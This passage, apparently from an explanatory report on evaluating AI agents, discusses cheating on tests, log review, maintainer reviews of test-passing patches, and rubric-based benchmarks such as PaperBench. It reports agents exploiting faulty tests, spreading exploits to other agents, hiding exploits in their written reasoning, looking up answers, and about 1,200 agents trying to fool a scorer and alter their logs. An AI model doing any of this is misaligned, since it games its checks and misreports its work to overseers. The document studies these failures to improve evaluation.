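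In larger networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. None of the code was labelled. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Cheating spread on only one of the two problems Vaid used in the networks. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

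Hu and colleagues offer a simple model of when an exploit spreads. Let *x* be the share of passing programs that contain the exploit, and suppose each new agent sees *k* of these programs as examples. While exploits are rare,

$$x_{t+1} \approx R\,x_t, \qquad R = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

where *θ*₁ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of its examples contains the exploit, and *u*₀ is the chance that it solves the task when none does. The exploit spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, *R* is about 0.6 on a task that agents solve honestly 80% of the time. On a task that they solve 20% of the time, *R* is 2.5.

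Hard tasks produce few honest solutions to dilute an exploit, which fits what Hu and colleagues observed when they passed code along chains of agents. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the exploits, but on tasks that a model solved at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains after the original cheating agent had gone. In some chains they became more common, and the code comments justifying them became more persuasive.

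Neither study involved a long project. Vaid's agents had at most 20 tool calls each, the first cheat was usually planted, and no honest program could pass the tests. But real projects also contain faulty tests, and an accepted exploit can stay in a shared code repository for weeks while other agents read it. A team that checks for cheating only at the end may find it in many places.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Over several weeks the hidden tests would probably need replacing, since every verdict gives the agents some information about them. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record may also help, though Vaid did not test this. Starting fresh agents looks useful. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only written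 notes, and 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. AI reviewers are also worth having. In Hu and colleagues' tests they blocked most exploits, but they also rejected some honest work, and most reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

### Reading the log

A grader can also inspect an agent's *log*, the record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. A log can reveal a copied answer that no test would catch. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs, and used language models to search the logs from four of the benchmarks, which is how they found the looked-up answers and invented results. They also discovered that one agent's software for a customer-service benchmark included actual test questions among its worked examples, so they had to exclude those runs after paying for them.

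Reading logs also uncovers false fails. Kirgis and colleagues examined the same customer-service benchmark and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, such as answer keys that broke the airline's stated policy. When they removed the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis is necessary for any credible evaluation of agents. They reject the objection that better benchmarks would make it redundant, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. The record so far supports them on this. They also reject the objection that a success should count however the agent achieved it, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and a copied answer predicts very little.

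A stronger objection is that log analysis relies on model judges that make mistakes themselves. When GPT-5 looked for the 25 faulty customer-service tasks, it found 23 but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged 9. Those judges were looking for faulty tasks, and error rates for detecting cheating may differ. About 22% of the flags from Vaid's first automatic detector were wrong, but a revised version was right at least 99% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing precise criteria, comparing the judge's labels with human ones, and then checking whether the flagged runs passed. If nearly all the cheating occurred in runs that failed anyway, it didn't inflate the score.

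The reasoning an agent writes in its log can also mislead. Hu and colleagues found that two of their four trained models omitted or disguised the exploit in their written reasoning nearly every time, so a reader has to check what the agent did as well as its explanation. The logs also need protection from tampering. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents spent days working together to fool an automatic scorer and tried to alter records of their actions, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports no sign that they managed to change the original transcripts.

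A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a log of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues list, GPT-5 could read it once for $1.25 and Claude Opus 4.1 for $15. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a judge reads the log only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its growing history at every step. Reading should therefore cost much less than the run.

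Exploits are harder to detect in runs of several days, because the evidence of a single exploit may be spread over parts of the log that no judge reads together. In its report on the July incident, METR (2026) describes more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". A sensible compromise is for models to search everything and for people to read the flagged passages, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate what the models missed.

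### Scoring a run that cheated

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It normally marks such runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of runs that cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
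| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The runs were the same in each case, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what the agent would have done without the exploit. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 20%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. Excluding them gives two out of five, or 40%. That figure is right if the agent cheats as readily on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, which seems more likely, the true rate is closer to 20% and excluding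 the cheats overstates it.

Rerunning the task until the agent happens not to cheat has the same bias as exclusion, because it keeps only the honest attempts. A rerun is much more informative if the testers first fix the flaw that the agent exploited. They should then rerun the other agents on the repaired task for a fair comparison, although this gets expensive for long projects.

Failing a run that cheated is the best default, since a customer who asked for a compiler and received a table of stored answers did not get what they asked for. The testers should also publish the share of runs that cheated and the score under the other rules, so that readers can see how much the choice of rule affects the result. Before failing a run, a person should confirm the flag and check that the instructions ruled out what the agent did. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often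 models cheat.

If an agent tries to cheat, fails, and then solves the task honestly, its work should pass, but the testers should report the attempt separately as evidence about how far to trust the agent. Kirgis and colleagues mention a run in which OpenAI's o3 looked for a leaked solution and didn't find it.

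## METR's reviews of code that had passed its tests

Hidden tests can show that a program works, but a software project's *maintainers*, the people who look after it, usually want more than that before they accept new code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a contributor proposes a change as a *pull request*. A maintainer reads it, then either *merges* it into the main code or asks for changes. Code is *mergeable* if a maintainer would merge it as it stands. METR has twice had people apply this standard to agents' code that automatic tests had also graded.

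### Eighteen tasks from two open-source projects

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 began with two findings that seemed to conflict. METR had measured a time horizon of about an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet experienced open-source developers in its randomised trial worked more slowly when they used AI, often on tasks of about that length. One possible explanation was that automatic tests were passing code that developers couldn't use.

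METR took 18 tasks from the trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the task description and a working copy of the code as it stood before the human solution. METR then ran the human developer's tests, which the agent never saw. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

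METR's researchers then picked one run per task and reviewed 15 of the 18. They judged none of the 15 mergeable, including the four that had passed every test. They looked for five kinds of failure:

| Problem | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
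| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

Every run had at least three of these problems. Apart from problems with the core function, they were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed, so the test result was a poor guide to the rest of the work. METR instructed the agent to run the project's formatting checks but didn't ask for documentation.

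One task was to write a function that cuts text at the boundaries of visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes stays whole. The agent's function passed all the tests and did the same job as the human-written one. But the agent didn't use an existing function for counting characters, added unnecessary type checks, and didn't provide adequate tests or documentation. METR thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

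Across the 15 runs, METR estimated an average repair time of 42 minutes. For the four that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. This is a much more favorable result than a merge rate of zero, although METR calls the estimates very rough. Four runs is also a very small sample. Even if half of all test-passing work were mergeable, reviewers would reject all four runs about one time in 16. The reviewers were METR's own researchers and knew that an AI had written the code.

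### 296 patches and four maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used real maintainers as reviewers and covered many more pieces of work. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The checker runs tests from the pull request that originally resolved the issue, and older tests that should still pass.

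METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its historical state, so that the maintainers could review it on GitHub much as they normally would. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written the patch. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. Patches for the same issue arrived in separate waves, and METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when an issue came up again.

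Unusually, METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader, because the projects' automatic checks wouldn't run on such old code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked these agents to write any. This excluded from the review a fault that all four passing runs had in August.

The main analysis uses maintainers' reviews only for patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted every failing patch as a rejection. An agent's raw merge rate therefore can't exceed its test score, and the study measures how often maintainers also accept patches that passed.

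### Why the maintainers also reviewed human patches

METR mixed 47 patches by people in with the agents' work. The projects had accepted all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divides each agent's merge rate by 0.68, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Averaged over the five models, the merge rate was 34.9 points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. If *t* is the average test score and *m* the average raw merge rate,

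$$t - m = 34.9, \qquad t - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives the approximate rates:

| | Agents | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainer would merge | 23% | 68% |
| Maintainer would merge, adjusted | 33% | 100% |

Maintainers turned down about 60% of the agents' test-passing patches, but they also turned down 32% of patches that their own projects had accepted, so the 60% doesn't reflect only the quality of the agents' work. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reported the raw figure, that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model. Adjusting for the 32% baseline lowers this to between a quarter and a half. METR summarises the adjusted result as "roughly half", though the averages above imply about 42%.

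The maintainers mostly objected to details in the human patches, which they rated on average as 90% of the way to being mergeable. When METR lowered the threshold to count any patch rated above 80%, the agents' score was still only about half their score on the tests.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept good patches with probability *g* and bad ones with probability *f*. If they accept a share *a* of the agents' passing patches, the share that is really mergeable is

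$$q = \frac{a - f}{g - f}$$

With *a* = 0.394, *g* = 0.68 and *f* = 0, this comes to about 58%. If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten, the figure falls to 51%, and METR's adjustment overstates the agents' performance. But the adjustment may also understate it, because contributors had often revised the human patches after review, whereas the agents' patches were first drafts.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error bars.

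### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other parts of the project, or it worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many test failures gave way to patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

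Better tests could catch many of the functional faults. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project called SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (about 20%) that had previously passed. But added tests can easily fail correct patches too. Before rejecting any patches, the SWE-ABS researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required particular details of the original human patch.

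Tests are less help with code quality, where reviewers may simply differ in taste. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul told LeadDev that good or bad style comes down to the maintainer's opinion. But some style choices also have practical consequences. One task in *FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is to send every warning in a program through one new function. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer who set the task treats this as grounds for rejection.

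FrontierCode is designed to grade repeatedly whether a patch is fit to merge. Maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks, writing down what they would require before merging. A patch that misses any of these requirements scores zero. Tests check some requirements, and a model judge checks others. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. *SWE-Gate* (2026) similarly turns requirements that maintainers raised in past reviews into separate tests. Both approaches reuse maintainers' judgment, but they cover only objections that somebody thought of in advance.

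Counting real merges on GitHub would take less work, but those merges often involve no independent review. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests from developers who used Anthropic's coding agent. In 95% of cases the pull request's author merged it, and in 90% nobody else had approved it. A merge also doesn't show that anyone checked the claimed benefit. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' merged fixes for slow code and found that, for most fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the code before the fix.

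### Small samples, older models and no second draft

The March study depends on the judgment of four people. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect a strict reviewer or a demanding project. The gap is probably real because it appears in all three projects, but the 24-point average could easily change with different reviewers.

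The evidence on progress over time is much weaker. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when it kept only models that had led the field at release. The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better* found that a flat line predicted the merge rates better than a rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five data points are too few to support this conclusion, because a flat line has fewer parameters to estimate and will often predict better when the data are few and noisy, even if there is a real upward trend. Commenters also objected that METR had mixed flagship models with cheaper ones.

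All the models in the study are now old. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* noted at the time that much of the excitement about AI coding was about its successors. METR lists this among the study's limitations, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says more recent models do appear to speed developers up. Scores on FrontierCode have also risen quickly. On its 100 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% in June 2026, and by October LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a revised version of the benchmark.

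Joel Becker, one of the March study's four authors, thinks gaps of this size close fast because AI capabilities double every three to six months. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes based on tests and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' reviews. At Becker's rate, the horizon based on maintainers' reviews would reach 50 minutes in roughly 8 to 16 months, but the horizon based on tests would also have grown by then. Test scores could therefore keep overstating how useful agents are, even as agents become far more useful.

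The agents also had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after review. METR fully accepts this objection. It says the results do not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better prompts or feedback might solve many of the problems. It suggests a future study comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch. That would be a fairer test, provided it also counted the maintainers' time, since an agent that needs five rounds of review may take more of the reviewer's time than it saves.

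### Good patches that the tests reject

METR counted every failing patch as a rejection, which assumes that the tests never reject good work. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found valid work for only one issue. METR did not pick these patches at random.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives reason to doubt that false fails are so rare. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, partly to remove unfair tests. It later had at least six engineers review each of 138 of the Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

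Of the 82, 49 had tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For instance, one issue in the code-checking tool pylint was a request for diagrams that show the types named in the code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails immediately. Another 26 had tests for work that the description left out. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them and its tests check all three.

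These 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% of flawed tasks that Epoch AI had estimated. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated that an even larger share had over-strict tests. Two model judges read each task's description and tests, and both flagged 23% of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches by leading agents that had failed only the tests for the new fix. Of these patches, 61% now passed. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed, so some of the newly passing patches are probably wrong. If all of them were right, the agents' scores would rise by 7 to 12 points.

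This does not necessarily contradict METR's finding of one issue in 27. Weaker agents fail mostly because their code is wrong. As agents improve, they solve more of the fair tasks, so unfair tests cause a larger share of their remaining failures. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries solved, but only 5% of those that nearly all 30 solved.

METR's adjusted gap of 24 points depends on how many of the failing patches a maintainer would have merged. If the share were one in 27, the gap would narrow by only about 2 points, while one in five would cut it by half, to about 12. The true share is probably closer to one in 27 for METR's older models, but a repeat of the study with current agents would need maintainers to review a random sample of the failing patches too.

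OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the issue didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass an unfair test. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had reached 95% on SWE-bench Verified by June, which leaves at most 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found faulty. It may have inferred some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code, but memorization probably contributed.

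OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice in July, after a similar audit estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. It attributes part of the problem to pull request tests, which developers write to confirm one particular change rather than to accept every valid solution.

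### What applies to projects of several weeks

The human patches in METR's SWE-bench sample changed about 17 lines on average, and the August tasks took people four hours at most. The basic finding should also apply to longer projects, perhaps more strongly, because the maintainers of a large program have to work around duplicated functions and missing documentation for years. But the 24-point gap is specific to small repairs in mature projects with exacting standards. Someone building a prototype alone might accept code that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject.

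A verdict of "merge as it stands" also becomes less informative as the work gets longer. Suppose a project has 20 changes like the August tasks, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of accepting each one. If the verdicts were independent, nearly every project would fail because a single rejected change would be enough to fail it, which is also why MirrorCode's all-or-nothing rule is so strict. Even if all 20 changes needed repair, at 26 minutes each the repairs would take about 9 hours, compared with 26 hours for a person to do the whole project from scratch. Repair time would therefore show that the agent had done most of the work. It could still mislead if an early design mistake affected everything built on it, because repairing the last change might then mean rewriting the first.

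Maintainers can read a 17-line patch in full, but not the tens of thousands of lines that an agent may write over several weeks. They would have to sample the code, rely partly on tests, or review it in stages, as companies do with their own staff. A human baseline would also be much harder to get. METR could take its 47 patches from work that volunteers had already finished. For a new 17-week project, it would have to pay people to do the whole project several times to learn how often reviewers reject good work.

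## PaperBench and HandsOffBench: projects split into many scored parts

A single verdict on several weeks of work doesn't show how much of it was good, so many testers split a project into small criteria and mark each one separately. An expert might need days to judge a whole research project but only minutes to check whether a script uses the right dataset. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate published machine-learning research. It divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 criteria, and a grader marks each one as met or not met.

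### How PaperBench divides a paper

In PaperBench, the agent gets a research paper and has to reproduce its experiments from scratch. Starace and colleagues estimate that this would take a human expert at least several days. The agent may search the internet but may not look at the original authors' code. A monitor searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden websites, and 10 runs scored zero for using them.

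The agent hands in its code with a script that should run every experiment. Testers run the script on a fresh machine, and only files that the script creates or changes count as results. An agent therefore can't type the paper's published numbers into a results file. It could still write a program that prints stored numbers, because the results grader is given the output but not the source code. The first agents scored close to zero on results, so they evidently didn't exploit this.

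The papers were all selected for special presentation at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. To keep replication practical, Starace and colleagues excluded pure theory and any paper that needed several linked machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or people to label data. They contacted researchers behind 42 papers, and 20 agreed to help. PaperBench therefore covers experiments that fit on one machine and leaves out much of the work that large AI companies do. It also leaves out choosing what to study, because the research question is already given.

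Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected it. This took many tens of hours per paper. The author also filled in details that the paper omits. The agent receives these details as an addendum but doesn't see the rubric.

Each rubric is a tree with a broad requirement at the top, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. This requirement splits into a branch for each contribution, and the branches keep dividing until they end in *leaves*, single requirements that an expert familiar with the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The smallest tree has 69 leaves and the largest has 1,963.

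There are three kinds of leaf. A code leaf tests whether the source code appears to implement a step correctly. An execution leaf tests whether that step ran when the testers ran the script. A result leaf tests whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, for example that removing one component of a method lowers its average score in every set-up.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that result leaves alone would be enough to define a replication. They added code and execution leaves so that an agent that falls short still gets credit for its progress. Only 566 leaves, about 7% of the total, concern results, compared with 3,674 for code and 4,076 for execution.

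These counts don't determine how much each kind contributes to the score. Every part of the tree has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its neighbours, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the parts below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of part *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The calculation starts at the leaves, which score 0 or 1, and works up to a single percentage for the paper. Dividing a branch into 100 leaves instead of 10 makes each leaf count for less but doesn't change the branch's weight. In a plain list of criteria, by contrast, the part of the project with the most entries dominates the total.

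### The model judge

Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues built a model judge. For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the code is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. Grading one attempt with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge cost about $66, compared with their estimate of $1,200 for an expert working 12 hours at $100 an hour.

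To check the judge, they graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the marks. Their main measure was the *F1 score*, which combines false passes and false fails in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of leaves that the judge correctly passed, *FP* the number of false passes and *FN* the number of false fails. Suppose people pass 40 leaves out of 100, and the judge passes 33 of those 40 and 7 that it should have failed. Its F1 score is 66/80, or about 0.83. Leaves that both the judge and the people fail don't enter the formula, so a judge can't get a high F1 score on poor work by failing everything.

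The o3-mini judge had an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking. It agreed with the human marks on 83% of leaves, so about one mark in six was wrong if the human marks were right, though experts also disagree with each other. OpenAI's larger o1 model had an only slightly higher F1 score, 0.84, and cost $830 per attempt.

The judge's F1 score was 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves, where it had to decide whether code was correct by reading it. The first agents earned nearly all their marks on code, the kind of leaf the judge graded least accurately.

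Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a consistent tendency to be lenient or strict does not. If the judge passes a share *f* of the leaves that it should fail, and fails a share *g* of those that it should pass, work that deserves a score of *s* will on average receive

$$s(1-g) + (1-s)f$$

With *s* = 20% and both error rates at 17%, the reported score is about 30%, because poor work gives the judge many more chances to make false passes than false fails. The false-pass rate on very weak attempts must have been much lower than 17%, since agents running o3-mini averaged only 2.6%. The rate could be higher for code that looks convincing but doesn't work. The test set contained replications that people had written or adapted from the original code, and Starace and colleagues recommend also testing judges on attempts designed to fool them.

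A better judge could also work from a less detailed rubric. In an early experiment, Starace and colleagues merged everything below the third level of a rubric tree, so that the judge marked whole branches at once. This cut the cost of grading tenfold and gave a similar score on one attempt, but the method did badly in other cases.

### Most of the code and few of the results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score in the main experiment, at 21.0%. Agents often stopped early, so Starace and colleagues also tried software that made the agents keep working until the 12-hour limit. This raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 16.1%.

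For comparison, PaperBench recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time, and were free to use AI assistants. After a week, only the best of the three continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

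| | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 working to the time limit, 20 papers | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The people wrote most of the required code but reproduced less than a tenth of the results, weighted by importance. Their overall score of 41% is therefore much higher than the share of findings they replicated.

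These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show what current agents can do. Later scores also need careful interpretation, because many testers use PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code leaves and never runs the agent's code. On that version, o1 scored 43.4%. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a smaller set of Code-Dev papers and stopped its agents after one hour. A high score on such a version may only mean that the agent wrote plausible code. For o1, Code-Dev scores were only weakly correlated with scores on the full benchmark (*r* = 0.48).

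### Who sets the weights

Consider a small tree with three branches. Code has weight 2, and the agent meets 80% of its criteria. Execution has weight 1, with 50% met, and results have weight 2, with none met. The score is

$$\frac{2(0.8) + 1(0.5) + 2(0)}{5} = \frac{2.1}{5} = 42\%$$

The agent has replicated nothing, but it scores slightly above the human experts' average. Suppose a second agent meets 40% of the criteria on every branch. It scores 40% and ranks below the first, even though it reproduced two fifths of the results. The ranking would reverse if results had weight 4 and the other branches weight 1 each, because the first agent would fall to 22% while the second stayed at 40%.

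In PaperBench, the engineers and the paper's author decide the weights together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores suggest that code carries nearly 60% of the total weight, since its marks of 35.4% for code and 1.8% and 0.7% for the other two categories combine to 21.0% overall. This is approximate because the figures are averages over 20 different trees. If it is right, an agent could score nearly 60% by writing perfect code and never running it.

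It is sensible to ask a paper's author which experiments matter most. But someone who wants to know whether AI can replicate research unaided may reasonably care only about the results, and someone who wants a helpful assistant may care mainly about the code. Starace and colleagues accept that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid, and because the rubrics are public, anyone can recalculate the scores with different weights. Testers should at least report the score for each kind of leaf, because the total doesn't distinguish work that is nearly finished from work that has never run.

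Weighted scoring also lets good work on one part of a project make up for a serious failure on another. Some benchmarks prevent this with a *gate*, a criterion the agent must meet to avoid failing the whole attempt. *DeliverBench* (2026) gives agents 11 multi-stage professional projects and averages weighted criteria, but certain faults reduce a project's score to zero.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Chen, 2026) passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion. The benchmark has 65 office tasks in fields such as insurance and medical billing, and the agent must follow a company handbook of up to 124 pages. Programs check 824 criteria, about 13 per task, including whether the agent did anything the handbook forbids. The best of 30 set-ups passed 36.2% of attempts. Partial credit would give the same agent a higher score, but an insurer would be unhappy with an employee who got 12 things right and then paid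 a forbidden claim.

### Why subtask scores don't add up to a project

The stages of a project also have to be consistent with one another. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests this with 32 everyday projects collected from people of varied backgrounds. Later stages of each project depend on decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones. The agent works in a simulated world with 70 web applications, and one project can take thousands of steps.

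Projects have 195 criteria on average. Programs called state checkers inspect the simulated world after the agent has finished, and rubric-based verifiers grade the files it produced. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with minimal supporting software and 38.5% with a more elaborate agent system, but no set-up completed a whole project.

As with MirrorCode's all-or-nothing rule, the score of zero out of 32 is partly a result of arithmetic. An agent with an independent 38.5% chance of completing each subtask would finish a project with only five subtasks less than 1% of the time. The zero therefore adds little information to the subtask scores.

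Chua also ran some of the subtasks on their own with the same criteria, and the agents did substantially better than they had inside the projects. Scores from subtasks tested in isolation therefore overstate an agent's chances on a project, even after allowing for that arithmetic.

Suppose an agent is organising a family reunion and miscounts the guests. It then books a venue that is too small, calculates the wrong cost per person and orders too little food. These later subtasks all fail, even if the agent does them competently with the number it has. If a tester gave it the venue booking as a separate task with the correct number of guests, it might succeed. Long runs can also cause new mistakes, such as when the agent forgets a decision it made a thousand steps earlier. The comparison doesn't separate inherited errors from new ones, but either would make isolated scores a poor guide to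 performance on the whole project.

Subtasks can also each succeed and still not fit together. The agent might book the venue for Sunday and send well-written invitations for Saturday. A rubric will catch this only if it has a criterion that compares the two dates. A project with 20 documents could need many such criteria, because it has 190 pairs of documents that could contradict each other.

Partial credit can reward an agent for doing nothing. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) asked agents to take over software projects and add requested changes. When the agents received a correct statement of what the finished software should do, their code built 96% of the time and kept existing features working 91% of the time. It passed the tests of the requested changes 9% of the time, and the agents delivered everything required in 8% of cases. Weighting the three checks equally would give an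 average score of 65%. An agent that returned the project untouched would presumably pass the first two checks and score 67%.

Agents sometimes come close to finishing whole projects. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding platform Replit in which agents build 17 web products through a series of 241 feature requests. An agent with a browser then follows 544 test plans, about 32 per product. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. Over three releases of one model family, the share of complete successes on the public products rose from 3% to 53%.

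A fairly small improvement on the parts could explain such a jump. If test plans were independent, an agent that passed 90% of them on average would produce a fully working product about 3% of the time, and one that passed 98% would do so about 52% of the time. A whole-project score can therefore stay near zero while agents improve steadily, then climb within a few model releases. Scores on HandsOffBench could do the same.

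### Partial credit and a pass mark of 0.95

The main argument for partial credit is that scores that stay at zero are of little use for comparing models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 46 tasks into a few subtasks. Agents work entirely through a terminal, and the tasks include repairing a robot's mapping software and reproducing scientific figures. Programs score each subtask from 0 to 1. Some subtasks are pass or fail, while others give credit for getting close, such as a measurement just outside the permitted range. The task's score is a weighted average of its subtask scores, usually with equal weights.

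An agent officially passes a task if it scores at least 0.95. Whether it can fail a whole subtask and still pass depends on how many subtasks there are. With five equal subtasks, failing one completely lowers the score to 0.80, so an agent can pass only if its inaccuracies are small. With 20, it could fail one completely and still pass, even if that one was the final product. Li and colleagues therefore give the final goal extra weight in some tasks.

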